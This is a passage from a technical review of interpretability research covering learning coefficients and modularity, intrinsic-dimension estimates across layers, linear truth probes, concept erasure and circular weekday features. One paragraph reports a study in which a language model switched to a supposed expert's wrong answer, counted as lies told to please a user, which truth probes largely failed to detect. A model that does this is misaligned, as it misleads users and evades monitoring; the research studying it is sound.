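According to *Patterning* (2026), among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours those with lower coefficients. Bayesian learning assigns probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits the data, so a solution with more low-loss volume around it gets more total probability. SGD doesn't do this, so the result doesn't automatically apply to it.

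The exact limit may also be too strict for a real network. Take a loss of 0.0001w² + w⁴ with one parameter. Well below a loss of 10⁻⁸, the quadratic term dominates and λ is 1/2, but well above it, the loss behaves like w⁴ and λ is effectively 1/4. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues therefore propose measuring λ at a stated tolerance. They also propose replacing the training loss with the difference from the original network's outputs, because two networks can have equal losses and still compute different functions. How to choose the tolerance is still an open problem.

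### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the low-loss volume of a large network directly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives an estimator for transformers, which samples random weight settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss:

```
estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)
```

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. A penalty on distance keeps the samples close to the trained weights. Without this penalty, the samples' average loss for x² + y² is 1/(nβ), so the formula gives the correct value of 1. In practice, the samples come from gradient steps with added random noise.

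This sampling is not guaranteed to converge, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out, and tuning it can take a lot of work. Researchers know the exact coefficients of some simpler models, such as deep networks without nonlinear functions, but not those of a large language model. It is therefore safer to compare estimates made with the same settings than to rely on their absolute values.

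Researchers have begun to use such comparisons to study language models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes work that used refined coefficients to follow how attention heads differentiate and specialise during training. These coefficients measure one part of a network or one kind of data at a time. They might detect when parts take on different roles, but they don't show that the parts work independently.

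### From flat directions to modules

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues propose a more direct link between flatness and modularity. They call a network degenerate if its weights can change without changing the function it computes. They start from the fact that free directions can interfere with each other. In x²y², either parameter can move alone but not both together, so the effective parameter count is 1. If the two directions didn't interfere, the count would be 0.

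Free directions in two unconnected modules can't interfere, because nothing in one module affects the other. If the modules are connected, some changes inside the first will alter its output to the second and may no longer be free. Other things being equal, a network with fewer connections between its modules should therefore have more freedom and a lower learning coefficient. If training favours low coefficients, it should also favour modular networks.

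They extend the argument to connections of different strengths. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.1 counts half as much as one of strength 1, and connections of strength 0.01 or less don't count. By this measure, very weak connections between modules could be harmless, but several moderately weak ones could matter as much as one strong connection.

The paper acknowledges a large gap in its argument, which holds the weights between modules fixed and so leaves out any freedom gained by changing them. Non-modular solutions might also be far more numerous, or have lower coefficients for some other reason.

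They also prove a narrower result about interactions in fully connected ReLU networks. Linear dependence among a layer's activations creates free directions, and so do ReLUs that switch on for exactly the same inputs. For each such free direction, one can rewrite the network so that at least one more pair of directions in neighbouring layers doesn't interact. The result requires the linear dependence or the match between ReLUs to be exact, which is rare in real networks.

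In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a practical version on four networks. In each layer, they discarded directions with almost no variance or almost no effect on the next layer, then chose new axes meant to reduce the number of interactions. To check whether this worked, they deleted as many interactions as they could, weakest first, while keeping the network's performance above a set level.

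In an image classifier, the new axes needed fewer interactions than PCA axes did. In two small language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, interactions remained relatively dense and the new axes were no easier to interpret. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so superposition could explain the failure. The parts of these models may also in fact interact densely, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

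## The dimension of activations from layer to layer

Since 2019, researchers have estimated the local dimension of activations at each layer of many networks. This dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among the activations. They usually find that it rises in the early or middle layers and falls towards the output, with values near 20 in layers of hundreds or thousands of units. In 2026, Schulte and Rügamer argued that these estimates do not measure the true dimension of the activations, and that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer.

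### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

In d dimensions, the volume within a distance r of a point is proportional to r^d. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact in its TwoNN estimator, which needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

A ball around a point that just reaches its nearest neighbour has radius r₁, and one that just reaches the second nearest has radius r₂. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the volume of the inner ball and the volume of the shell between the two balls are random quantities with the same distribution. The shell is therefore larger than the inner ball half the time, and in those cases the outer ball has more than twice the inner ball's volume. Doubling a ball's volume increases its radius by 100% in one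 dimension, 41% in two and only 3.5% in twenty, so the second neighbour in a high-dimensional set is barely farther away than the first. The density changes both distances by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio r₂/r₁.

The exact result is that the ratio exceeds μ with probability μ to the power −d. The logarithm of the ratio then has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate

```
d = 1 / average of log(r₂ / r₁)
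```

To apply this to a layer, one runs the network on many inputs, records an activation vector for each, and averages the log ratio over all the vectors. An average of 0.05 means the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, and gives a dimension of 20. At 100 dimensions the gap is only about 1%, so small errors in the ratios matter more.

Facco and colleagues estimated d by fitting a line to the sorted log ratios. They left out the largest 10% because a few extreme ratios can distort the fit. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, leaving these out changed the estimate from 6 to 22.

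The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, uses the k nearest neighbours of a point, at distances T₁ to T_k:

```
d at one point = 1 / average of log(T_k / T_i), for i = 1 to k − 1
```

With four neighbours at distances 1.00, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.07, the three logarithms average 0.045, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.045, or about 22. The estimate from a single point is noisy, so researchers combine the estimates from many points. TwoNN is the special case with k = 2.

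A third estimator, Gride, compares a point's distances to farther neighbours, such as the 64th and the 32nd. Denti, Doimo and colleagues designed it to be less sensitive to noise than TwoNN and to show how the estimate changes with distance (*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, 2021).

The estimated dimension can change a lot with sample size. Facco and colleagues generated 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2, the plane's dimension. Larger samples gave higher estimates because neighbouring points were close enough together for the noise to affect the distances between them.

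### The rise and fall

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises and then falls across the layers of image classifiers. Networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer classified new images better. They found neither pattern in untrained networks or in networks that had learned random labels. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, reported a similar rise and fall in transformers for proteins and images.

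*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo et al., 2024) extended the finding to five language models and three text datasets. Each model had a phase of high estimated dimension, in which its activations first became useful for other language tasks. Models that entered this phase at an earlier layer were better at predicting text. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the core linguistic processing happens in this phase.

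More recent measurements cover many more models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) compares six models from three families. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) studies 28 models as they answer questions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table also includes the language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested.

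| Study | Layer width | Text and token position | Vectors per layer | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mabrok | 768 to 2,048 | WikiText (Wikipedia articles), every token | about 1,800 | peaks of 19 to 22 (TwoNN), 23 to 30 (maximum likelihood) |
| Joshi and colleagues | 768 to 4,096 | mostly multiple-choice questions, last token | one per question | about 5 to 37 over all layers |
| Baroni and colleagues | over 3,500 | 100-word WikiText passages, last token | five samples of 10,000 | peak in the middle layers, sometimes a second one later |
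| Schulte and Rügamer | 4,096 | WikiText prompts, last token | 10,000 | rise in early layers, slight fall later |

The peaks in Mabrok's study hardly changed when the layers were more than twice as wide, but they differed greatly between estimators. For the same activations from OPT-1.3B, TwoNN gave a peak of 20.9 and maximum likelihood gave 29.1.

The profile also depends on which activations one records. Joshi and colleagues found a clear hump in the outputs of the MLP layers, but a more gradual change in the residual stream. The hump appeared only on tasks where a model did well above its baseline. They could not confirm that the last layer's dimension predicts performance well. It was only weakly related to accuracy, and the relation disappeared when they considered only models that beat the baseline.

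### The argument that dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer's argument depends on the Lipschitz property. A function is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number L, it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. Linear and convolutional layers, ReLUs, residual additions and normalisation layers are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them.

Suppose that L is 10 and that the share of inputs within distance r of some point is r^d, so the pointwise dimension there is d. Every input within r/10 of the point ends up within r of the point's output, so the share of outputs within r is at least (r/10)^d. The factor of 10 matters at any particular distance, but log 10 becomes negligible next to log r as r shrinks to zero, so the dimension of the outputs there is at most d. The same holds for any other value of L, however large.

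If every layer is Lipschitz, the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. The estimates sometimes rise anyway, so even their relative changes are unreliable evidence about the true dimension. Underestimating by a constant factor would not explain this, because the estimates would then still rise and fall with the true dimension. The estimates also rose when Schulte and Rügamer analysed each category of images separately, so the rise did not come from mixing categories with different dimensions.

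A second argument applies to language models. They prove that the true dimension of the activations is zero because tokens are discrete. They do not extend this proof to images, since one can imagine a smooth range of images between any two, even if a computer stores only some of them.

Their third criticism is that the estimators give values that are far too low in high dimensions. They drew 5,000 points at random from balls of known dimension, and both TwoNN and maximum likelihood underestimated the dimension by a margin that grew as the true dimension increased. This happens because no sample of practical size fills a high-dimensional space. For a point at the centre of a ball with 5,000 points in it, the nearest neighbour is typically about 1% of the way to the surface in two dimensions, 65% of the way in 20, and 92% of the way in 100. In high dimensions, a point's neighbourhood therefore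 takes in most of the ball, and the assumption of constant density fails for points near the surface.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension can also be too high. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) describes how a few points near the centre of the data can become the nearest neighbours of many others, which inflates estimates for the vectors that a language model assigns to its vocabulary.

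### What the curves follow

Schulte and Rügamer then asked why the estimates follow a regular pattern. In language models, the distances between activation vectors grow from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1 and raises the estimate. For example, neighbours at distances 10 and 11 give an estimate of 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the estimate rises to 20.5. In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly faster, and the estimate falls.

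The vectors also get longer, and Schulte and Rügamer see this expansion as a driver of the pattern. Equal expansion in every direction would leave the ratio of the two distances unchanged, so to produce the pattern, the expansion has to be stronger in some directions than in others.

They therefore measured how evenly the variance spreads over perpendicular directions by computing the entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, which is the logarithm of the entropy-based effective rank. In language models, convolutional networks and image transformers, this entropy rose and fell much as the dimension estimates did. They suggest reading the usual curves of dimension across layers as a sign of how variance spreads over linear directions.

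This reading is based on a resemblance between curves, but there are reasons not to treat the two measures as equivalent. Ansuini and colleagues reported that linear measures such as PCA did not reproduce their results. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites a study of language models in which local dimension followed how the meaning of a text builds up from its parts, while linear dimension followed more superficial properties. A local estimate may therefore contain information that the entropy lacks.

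### Whether attention fits the argument

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard form of attention does not strictly meet the Lipschitz condition, because no single L works for all possible inputs. For example, a token whose vector is zero attends equally to every token. A small change to this vector shifts the token's attention towards some tokens and away from others. The effect on the output grows with the variance of the other tokens' vectors, which has no upper limit.

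This does not make the usual interpretation valid. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), explains that attention is Lipschitz when its inputs stay within a ball of fixed size, with a bound that grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. As Schulte and Rügamer point out, any actual set of prompts has a maximum length and produces vectors of limited size. Their proof works for any value of L, however large.

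A more serious difficulty with transformers is that the theorem applies to a layer's entire input and output, but studies usually record a single token position. Attention can bring information to that position from others. In an image transformer, for instance, the classification token starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension is zero. After the first attention layer, it depends on the image, and its dimension can be higher.

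Schulte and Rügamer recorded this token in their image transformers and the last token in their language models. By their theorem, the dimension at one position cannot exceed that of the whole input, but it could still rise from layer to layer. The argument holds for convolutional networks, where they recorded the entire output of each layer. For language models, the case against a literal reading has to rely on the result that the true dimension is zero.

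### Dimension at a finite distance

All these theorems concern distances that shrink to zero, but an estimator uses the distances between sampled points. For example, if 100 points are spread evenly over a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide, neighbouring points are about 0.01 apart. That is ten times the width of the strip, so the estimated dimension is close to 1. With a million points it would be close to 2. If a layer then multiplies the short side by 1,000, the strip becomes a square, and the same 100 points give an estimate close to 2. The layer is Lipschitz and the true dimension is 2 both before and after it, but the dimension at the scale of the sample rises from about 1 to about 2.

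*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) uses the same effect to explain why dimension estimates often rise near the input. If one coordinate of the data varies far more than the others, the data look one-dimensional until the network evens out the difference. In the convolutional networks trained on artificial data in that study, the estimates fell with depth without first rising.

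Facco and colleagues, who invented TwoNN, wanted to estimate dimension at a finite distance. They give the example of a molecule with N atoms, whose possible shapes form a set of dimension 3N. They call this figure irrelevant in practice, because collisions between neighbouring atoms prevent the molecule from moving far in most of these directions. A useful estimate would count only the directions in which it can move significantly. Schulte and Rügamer's proof is not an objection to this kind of estimate.

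But Facco and colleagues also say that the estimate should be treated as the number of relevant directions only if it stays constant over a range of sample sizes, as it did at 2 for the noisy plane. Studies of neural networks often skip this check. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) found broadly similar patterns across layers for different neighbourhood sizes in two models. This supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that the estimated dimension at each layer stays constant.

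Some claims do depend on the true dimension. Mabrok assumes that a model's activations lie on a smooth surface of dimension k and proves a limit on how well a finite vocabulary can cover it. Under this limit, halving the average squared error takes 2 to the power k/2 times as many tokens. For OPT-1.3B, the TwoNN estimate of k gives a factor of about 1,400, and the maximum-likelihood estimate gives about 24,000. The activations alone do not determine k, because a countable set of activation vectors can lie on smooth surfaces of many different dimensions.

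### Neighbours that share a word

Later work has shown how much the estimates depend on the choice of text. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 passages that ended in each kind of word. It applied Gride to the 64th and 128th neighbours of the last token's vector. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

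Vectors for the same word in different contexts tend to lie close together, so the estimate depends on how many passages each word has. If each word has more passages than the number of neighbours the estimator uses, all the neighbours can come from the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. With only a few passages per word, most neighbours come from other words, and the estimate describes how words differ from one another. The average noun had about four passages and the average preposition more than 200, so the first comparison mixed these two quantities.

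Osman and colleagues worked out where the switch should happen. With N passages divided equally among n words, and a farther neighbour of rank k, it begins at

```
n = N / k
```

For 10,000 passages and the 128th neighbour, the formula predicts a switch at about 78 different nouns. In tests with 1 to 10,000 different nouns and six neighbourhood sizes, the estimated dimension fell as nouns were added, then began to rise where the formula predicted. Other models showed the same pattern.

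At the switch itself, the dimension estimate was low in the early layers and rose to the level of the high group by the last ones. In the early and middle layers, nearly all the neighbours that could be the same word were the same word, but in the most varied samples this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the last layers. A change in which words are neighbours can therefore raise the measured dimension.

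Comparisons of dimension are safer when the texts match closely. Baroni and colleagues built pairs of sentences with the same length and last word that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined their clauses. The "and" version listed statements, while the "that" version nested them. In all six models, the nested sentences had a higher estimated dimension, starting around the middle-layer peak or earlier. Removing a single layer also tended to change the model's next word more often for nested sentences. The study's absolute values were less informative, since they were highest for the 100-word passages and much lower for sentences of 8 to 18 words.

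*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) follows Schulte and Rügamer in distinguishing an estimator's behavior from the dimension of the underlying set. It uses curves from convolutional networks to study the geometry of activations and the effect of calibrating the estimator.

### What a figure of 20 dimensions means

An estimated dimension of 20 does not guarantee that a layer can be compressed to 20 numbers without losing useful information. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) trained a network to compress an image classifier's final representation from 512 numbers to 19, its estimated dimension. Accuracy on a test with 100 categories fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the compressed version kept most of the useful information but made about 40% more errors. A better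 mapping might have kept more.

The figure also doesn't limit the number of linear directions the activations span or the number of features the layer stores. Even a one-dimensional curve can extend along a hundred linear directions. Keeping only 20 directions of a 4,096-dimensional layer could therefore destroy most of what the layer represents.

A dimension estimate of 20 means that, for the given texts, token position, number of vectors and neighbourhood size, the distances between neighbouring activations resemble those in an evenly filled 20-dimensional space. With TwoNN, the second neighbour is on average about 5% farther away than the first. If another layer gives 10 under the same conditions, its activations are arranged differently at that scale, but further experiments are needed to tell whether the network uses the difference.

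## What probes show about where information sits

To learn what a layer's activations represent, which a dimension estimate doesn't show, researchers train probes. These are small models that predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations of a fixed network. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement usually worked on other kinds, but they failed almost completely to detect lies the model told to please a user.

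An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations. Showing that the information sits in few dimensions and showing that the network uses it each require a different experiment, although people often draw these conclusions from the probe alone.

### A truth probe, step by step

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained one as follows:

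1. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. At each layer, they recorded the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the final full stop.
2. They set aside 478 sentences for testing and subtracted the average activation vector of the other 1,116 from every vector.
3. On those 1,116 sentences, they fitted a weight vector w by logistic regression, which turns the score w · h of an activation vector h into a probability that the sentence is true.
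4. They scored the test sentences and computed the AUROC, the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

The vector w is the "truth direction" at that layer. From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the test sentences. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would do the same. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

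Even at layer 25, probes failed to generalize to harder statements. A probe trained on claims about lists of two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the layer did contain the information, but along a different direction.

### Truth on new data and larger models

Ying and colleagues trained separate truth probes on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the others. To collect lies told to please a user, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred another answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. The truth probes scored only about 0.55 on these cases. An 8-billion-parameter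 Llama showed a similar pattern, so the failure isn't limited to small models.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so a general truth direction exists, even though training on one domain doesn't find it.

Other tests also found partial transfer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a truth direction for medical statements held up across writing styles and specialties, but varied between question sets and failed on negation. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) moved probes from one language model to another, using unlabelled text to align the two models' activations. The simplest probes, which use the difference between the two classes' average activations, transferred best, but probes for behaviour meant to please the user transferred poorly.

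*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task often failed on others. These failures are evidence against a single truth direction, but a low cosine between two probes is weak evidence, because the probes may differ mainly along directions in which activations barely vary. For example, if activations vary only along the first of two axes, probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) rank every input identically, although their cosine is −0.92. In Ying and colleagues' data, most of the 8,192 dimensions had very little variance. Ordinary cosines explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while cosines weighted by the variance of the test data explained 98%.

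### What a high score can hide

Poulis and colleagues had fewer training sentences than dimensions, so their probes could have fitted those sentences perfectly even with random labels. If a 768-dimensional layer produces 768 activation vectors in general position (here, none is a linear combination of the others), a probe can give each vector a score of 1 or −1 by solving 768 linear equations in 768 unknown weights, which have a solution for any labels. With twice as many vectors in general position, a probe can still perfectly separate half of all possible labellings. Accuracy on the training data is therefore not very informative until the number of examples is well above the number of dimensions.

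Held-out data solve this problem but not a related one. The same words appear in training and test sentences, so a probe can memorise an answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, matching the 45 part-of-speech tags in the real task, and trained the same kind of probe on both. Selectivity is the real accuracy minus the control accuracy. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

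| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank at most 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and over 20 points of memorisation. But control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that activations may encode what the control task needs. The control label depends only on the word, so a layer that represents word identity clearly will make the control task easier.

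A probe may also score well because the answer can be predicted from the wording of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple classifiers on short strings of characters or words from the inputs to several published probes. For a user's age, gender, education and social status, these classifiers reached 92–98% accuracy, compared with 94–98% for probes on a chat model's activations. For the locations of places in New York City, the place names alone explained 33% of the variance, compared with 22% for probes on a 7-billion-parameter model and 36% for probes on a 70-billion-parameter model.

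Truth probes did much better in this comparison. Garg trained a text classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where it was 49% accurate. The published probes reached 97% on the same transfer, so they must have used something other than wording.

What a probe finds may not be due to training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to monitor each layer of an image classifier. In an untrained digit classifier, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through random layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on a task with 1,000 classes, it fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

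Layers can't add information about an image, so these falls show that the information becomes easier to read. The XOR network is a small example, since a linear probe can read the answer from its hidden activations but not from its inputs. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that information is absent.

### Counting the dimensions a property needs

Researchers can measure how many dimensions a property needs by limiting how many a probe can use. Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe could use only ten combinations of ELMo's activations, but it still assigned words one of 45 part-of-speech tags with 97% accuracy, almost as accurately as the unrestricted probe.

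Another way is to look for a small set of neurons that holds the information. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, did this for grammatical properties such as tense and number in 36 languages. They fitted a normal distribution to the activations for each value of a property. This also gave them the distribution for any subset of neurons, so they could test many subsets without retraining. They built each set by repeatedly adding the most helpful neuron. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons in BERT held most of the information they could find, compared with about 10 in fastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word. These counts depend on the choice of axes, since a property spread evenly over all 768 neurons could still lie along a single direction.

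Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, asked how many dimensions a probe needs if it has to transfer. They trained probes to detect whether a small Gemma model had answered trivia questions correctly, keeping only the directions with the largest singular values in the training activations. The table gives the share of the full probe's advantage over guessing that remained:

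| Directions kept, of 2,304 | New questions from the same set | HaluEval | PopQA (obscure subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | not significant |

A compressed representation can thus seem adequate when tested on familiar questions but lose most of the information that is useful on unfamiliar ones. The method keeps the largest directions first, so even a signal in a single weak direction would be lost until enough directions were kept to include it. The table therefore doesn't show that correctness occupies 256 dimensions.

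Bhandari and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes beat linear ones in five of six tests on new datasets, and concluded that one direction misses part of the signal. Their labels allow another explanation. They added "True" or "False" after each answer, and the probe had to predict whether that word matched the answer's correctness, which stopped it from relying on cues such as answer length. Whether two yes-or-no facts match is XOR with the labels swapped, so even if the model represented correctness along a single direction, a linear probe would fail unless the model had also compared correctness with the added word. A nonlinear probe could make that comparison itself.

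### Erasing a property

A third approach is to delete directions until no linear probe can read the property. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation vector. No linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression.

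A property with k classes can be linearly erased by removing at most k − 1 directions. Two class averages lie on a line, three lie on a plane, and k lie in a space of at most k − 1 dimensions. Removing those dimensions makes the averages equal, so a linear probe can no longer recover the property. The LEACE method does this while changing the activations as little as possible. In BERT, it erased 18 parts of speech by removing 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions it used, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tested this count on document vectors and found exactly k − 1 altered directions.

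The older method removes more because a probe's direction usually differs from the line between the averages. Suppose true statements have average activations of (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best probe weights the coordinates 4 to 1 and is right 87% of the time. If we delete its direction, (4, 1), a new probe is still right 65% of the time. If we instead delete (1, 1), the direction between the averages, no probe does better than guessing.

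Removing one direction can linearly erase any yes-or-no property from any network's activations, so erasing a property this way isn't evidence that the network stores it in one dimension. Ying and colleagues applied the older method to truth and found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements well across all their domains. Removing a single direction can still linearly erase truth from the same activations.

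Linear erasure can also leave the information intact. In XOR, the inputs in both classes average (0.5, 0.5), so linear erasure changes nothing, and a probe with one hidden layer can still recover the class.

### Whether the network uses the information

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. They can add a multiple of the probe's direction, erase the property from the activations, or copy in activations from a run on a different input (patching).

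Even when a probe reads information accurately, intervening on that information may not change the model's output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. Intervening along one direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no detectable effect in BAGEL. In image transformers trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count from object tokens in the final layer, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. The reverse happened in middle layers, where patching changed the answer although probes could read little.

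*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Steering a model along truth directions has small effects on its answers. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a plausible wrong answer. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The general direction may be a combination that helps a probe but that the model doesn't use in its own computation. If so, it could be useful for monitoring a model but not for making it more truthful.

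Erasing part-of-speech information had much larger effects. Belrose and colleagues erased it from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-30B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.62 when they erased random subspaces of the same size. This is strong evidence that the model depends on the erased directions, but weaker evidence that parts of speech are the reason, because those directions may carry other information and probably hold more variance than random ones. The increase in loss also depends on the erasure method. In LLaMA-7B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, while a cruder method raised it to 3.24.

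### Days of the week on a circle

Some properties need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude can count as two independent features, but a circle can't be split this way, because knowing one of a point's coordinates narrows the other to two values.

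Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, and Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62 along the direction that points to Monday. Telling which of them comes after Monday therefore requires a second coordinate.

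Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the view that these models use circular representations of the days of the week to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) found that adding noise to as few as two dimensions impaired reasoning about time. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition, so a model may depend on the subspace containing the circle without calculating by moving around it.

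The circular shape may come from the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months are mentioned together depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry produces circles in simple word-vector models. We would therefore expect a circle even if the network never used it for arithmetic.

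Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with late Monday lying towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that named a time and a day. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. The time of day moved a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing activations around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while an equally large push along the time component outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

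Moving activations around the weekday circle in an early layer changed the model's output little near each day and quickly between days. This suggests that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states, which would have a local dimension of 0, rather than as a continuous ring, which would have a local dimension of 1.

### Many readable directions

A representation can be high-dimensional even if truth, tense and many other properties can each be read from one direction. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents 4,096 independent yes-or-no properties along perpendicular directions of equal variance. A linear probe can read each property perfectly from one direction, yet the layer's rank and participation ratio are both 4,096. With superposition, a layer could represent even more properties than it has dimensions.

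Counting successful probes doesn't give the dimension either. On the weekday circle, the direction that points to Monday gives Monday a value of 1 and every other day at most 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The same works for the other days. Seven accurate probes with different directions can therefore all read from one two-dimensional plane.

A single property can involve many directions. Ying and colleagues first found five truth directions shared by all their domains, then nine more shared by only some, then four for each separate domain. An accurate probe finds one direction that works for its training data, but the same property may be readable from many others.

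## Modules as in software: strong links inside, weak links outside

Spectra, dimension estimates and probes help test the claim that what trained networks learn occupies few dimensions. The claim that their computation divides into modules needs different tests. The usual model for this division is software, which engineers divide into parts they can write, check and replace one at a time. Daniel Filan's dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, calls some form of modularity a "seeming prerequisite" for understanding networks as multi-step computer programs.

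### One program written twice

Both programs below add up a shopping bill. They take 10% off any item that costs more than 50, then add 20% tax.

```
def discounted(price):
    return price * 0.9 if price > 50 else price

def taxed(price):
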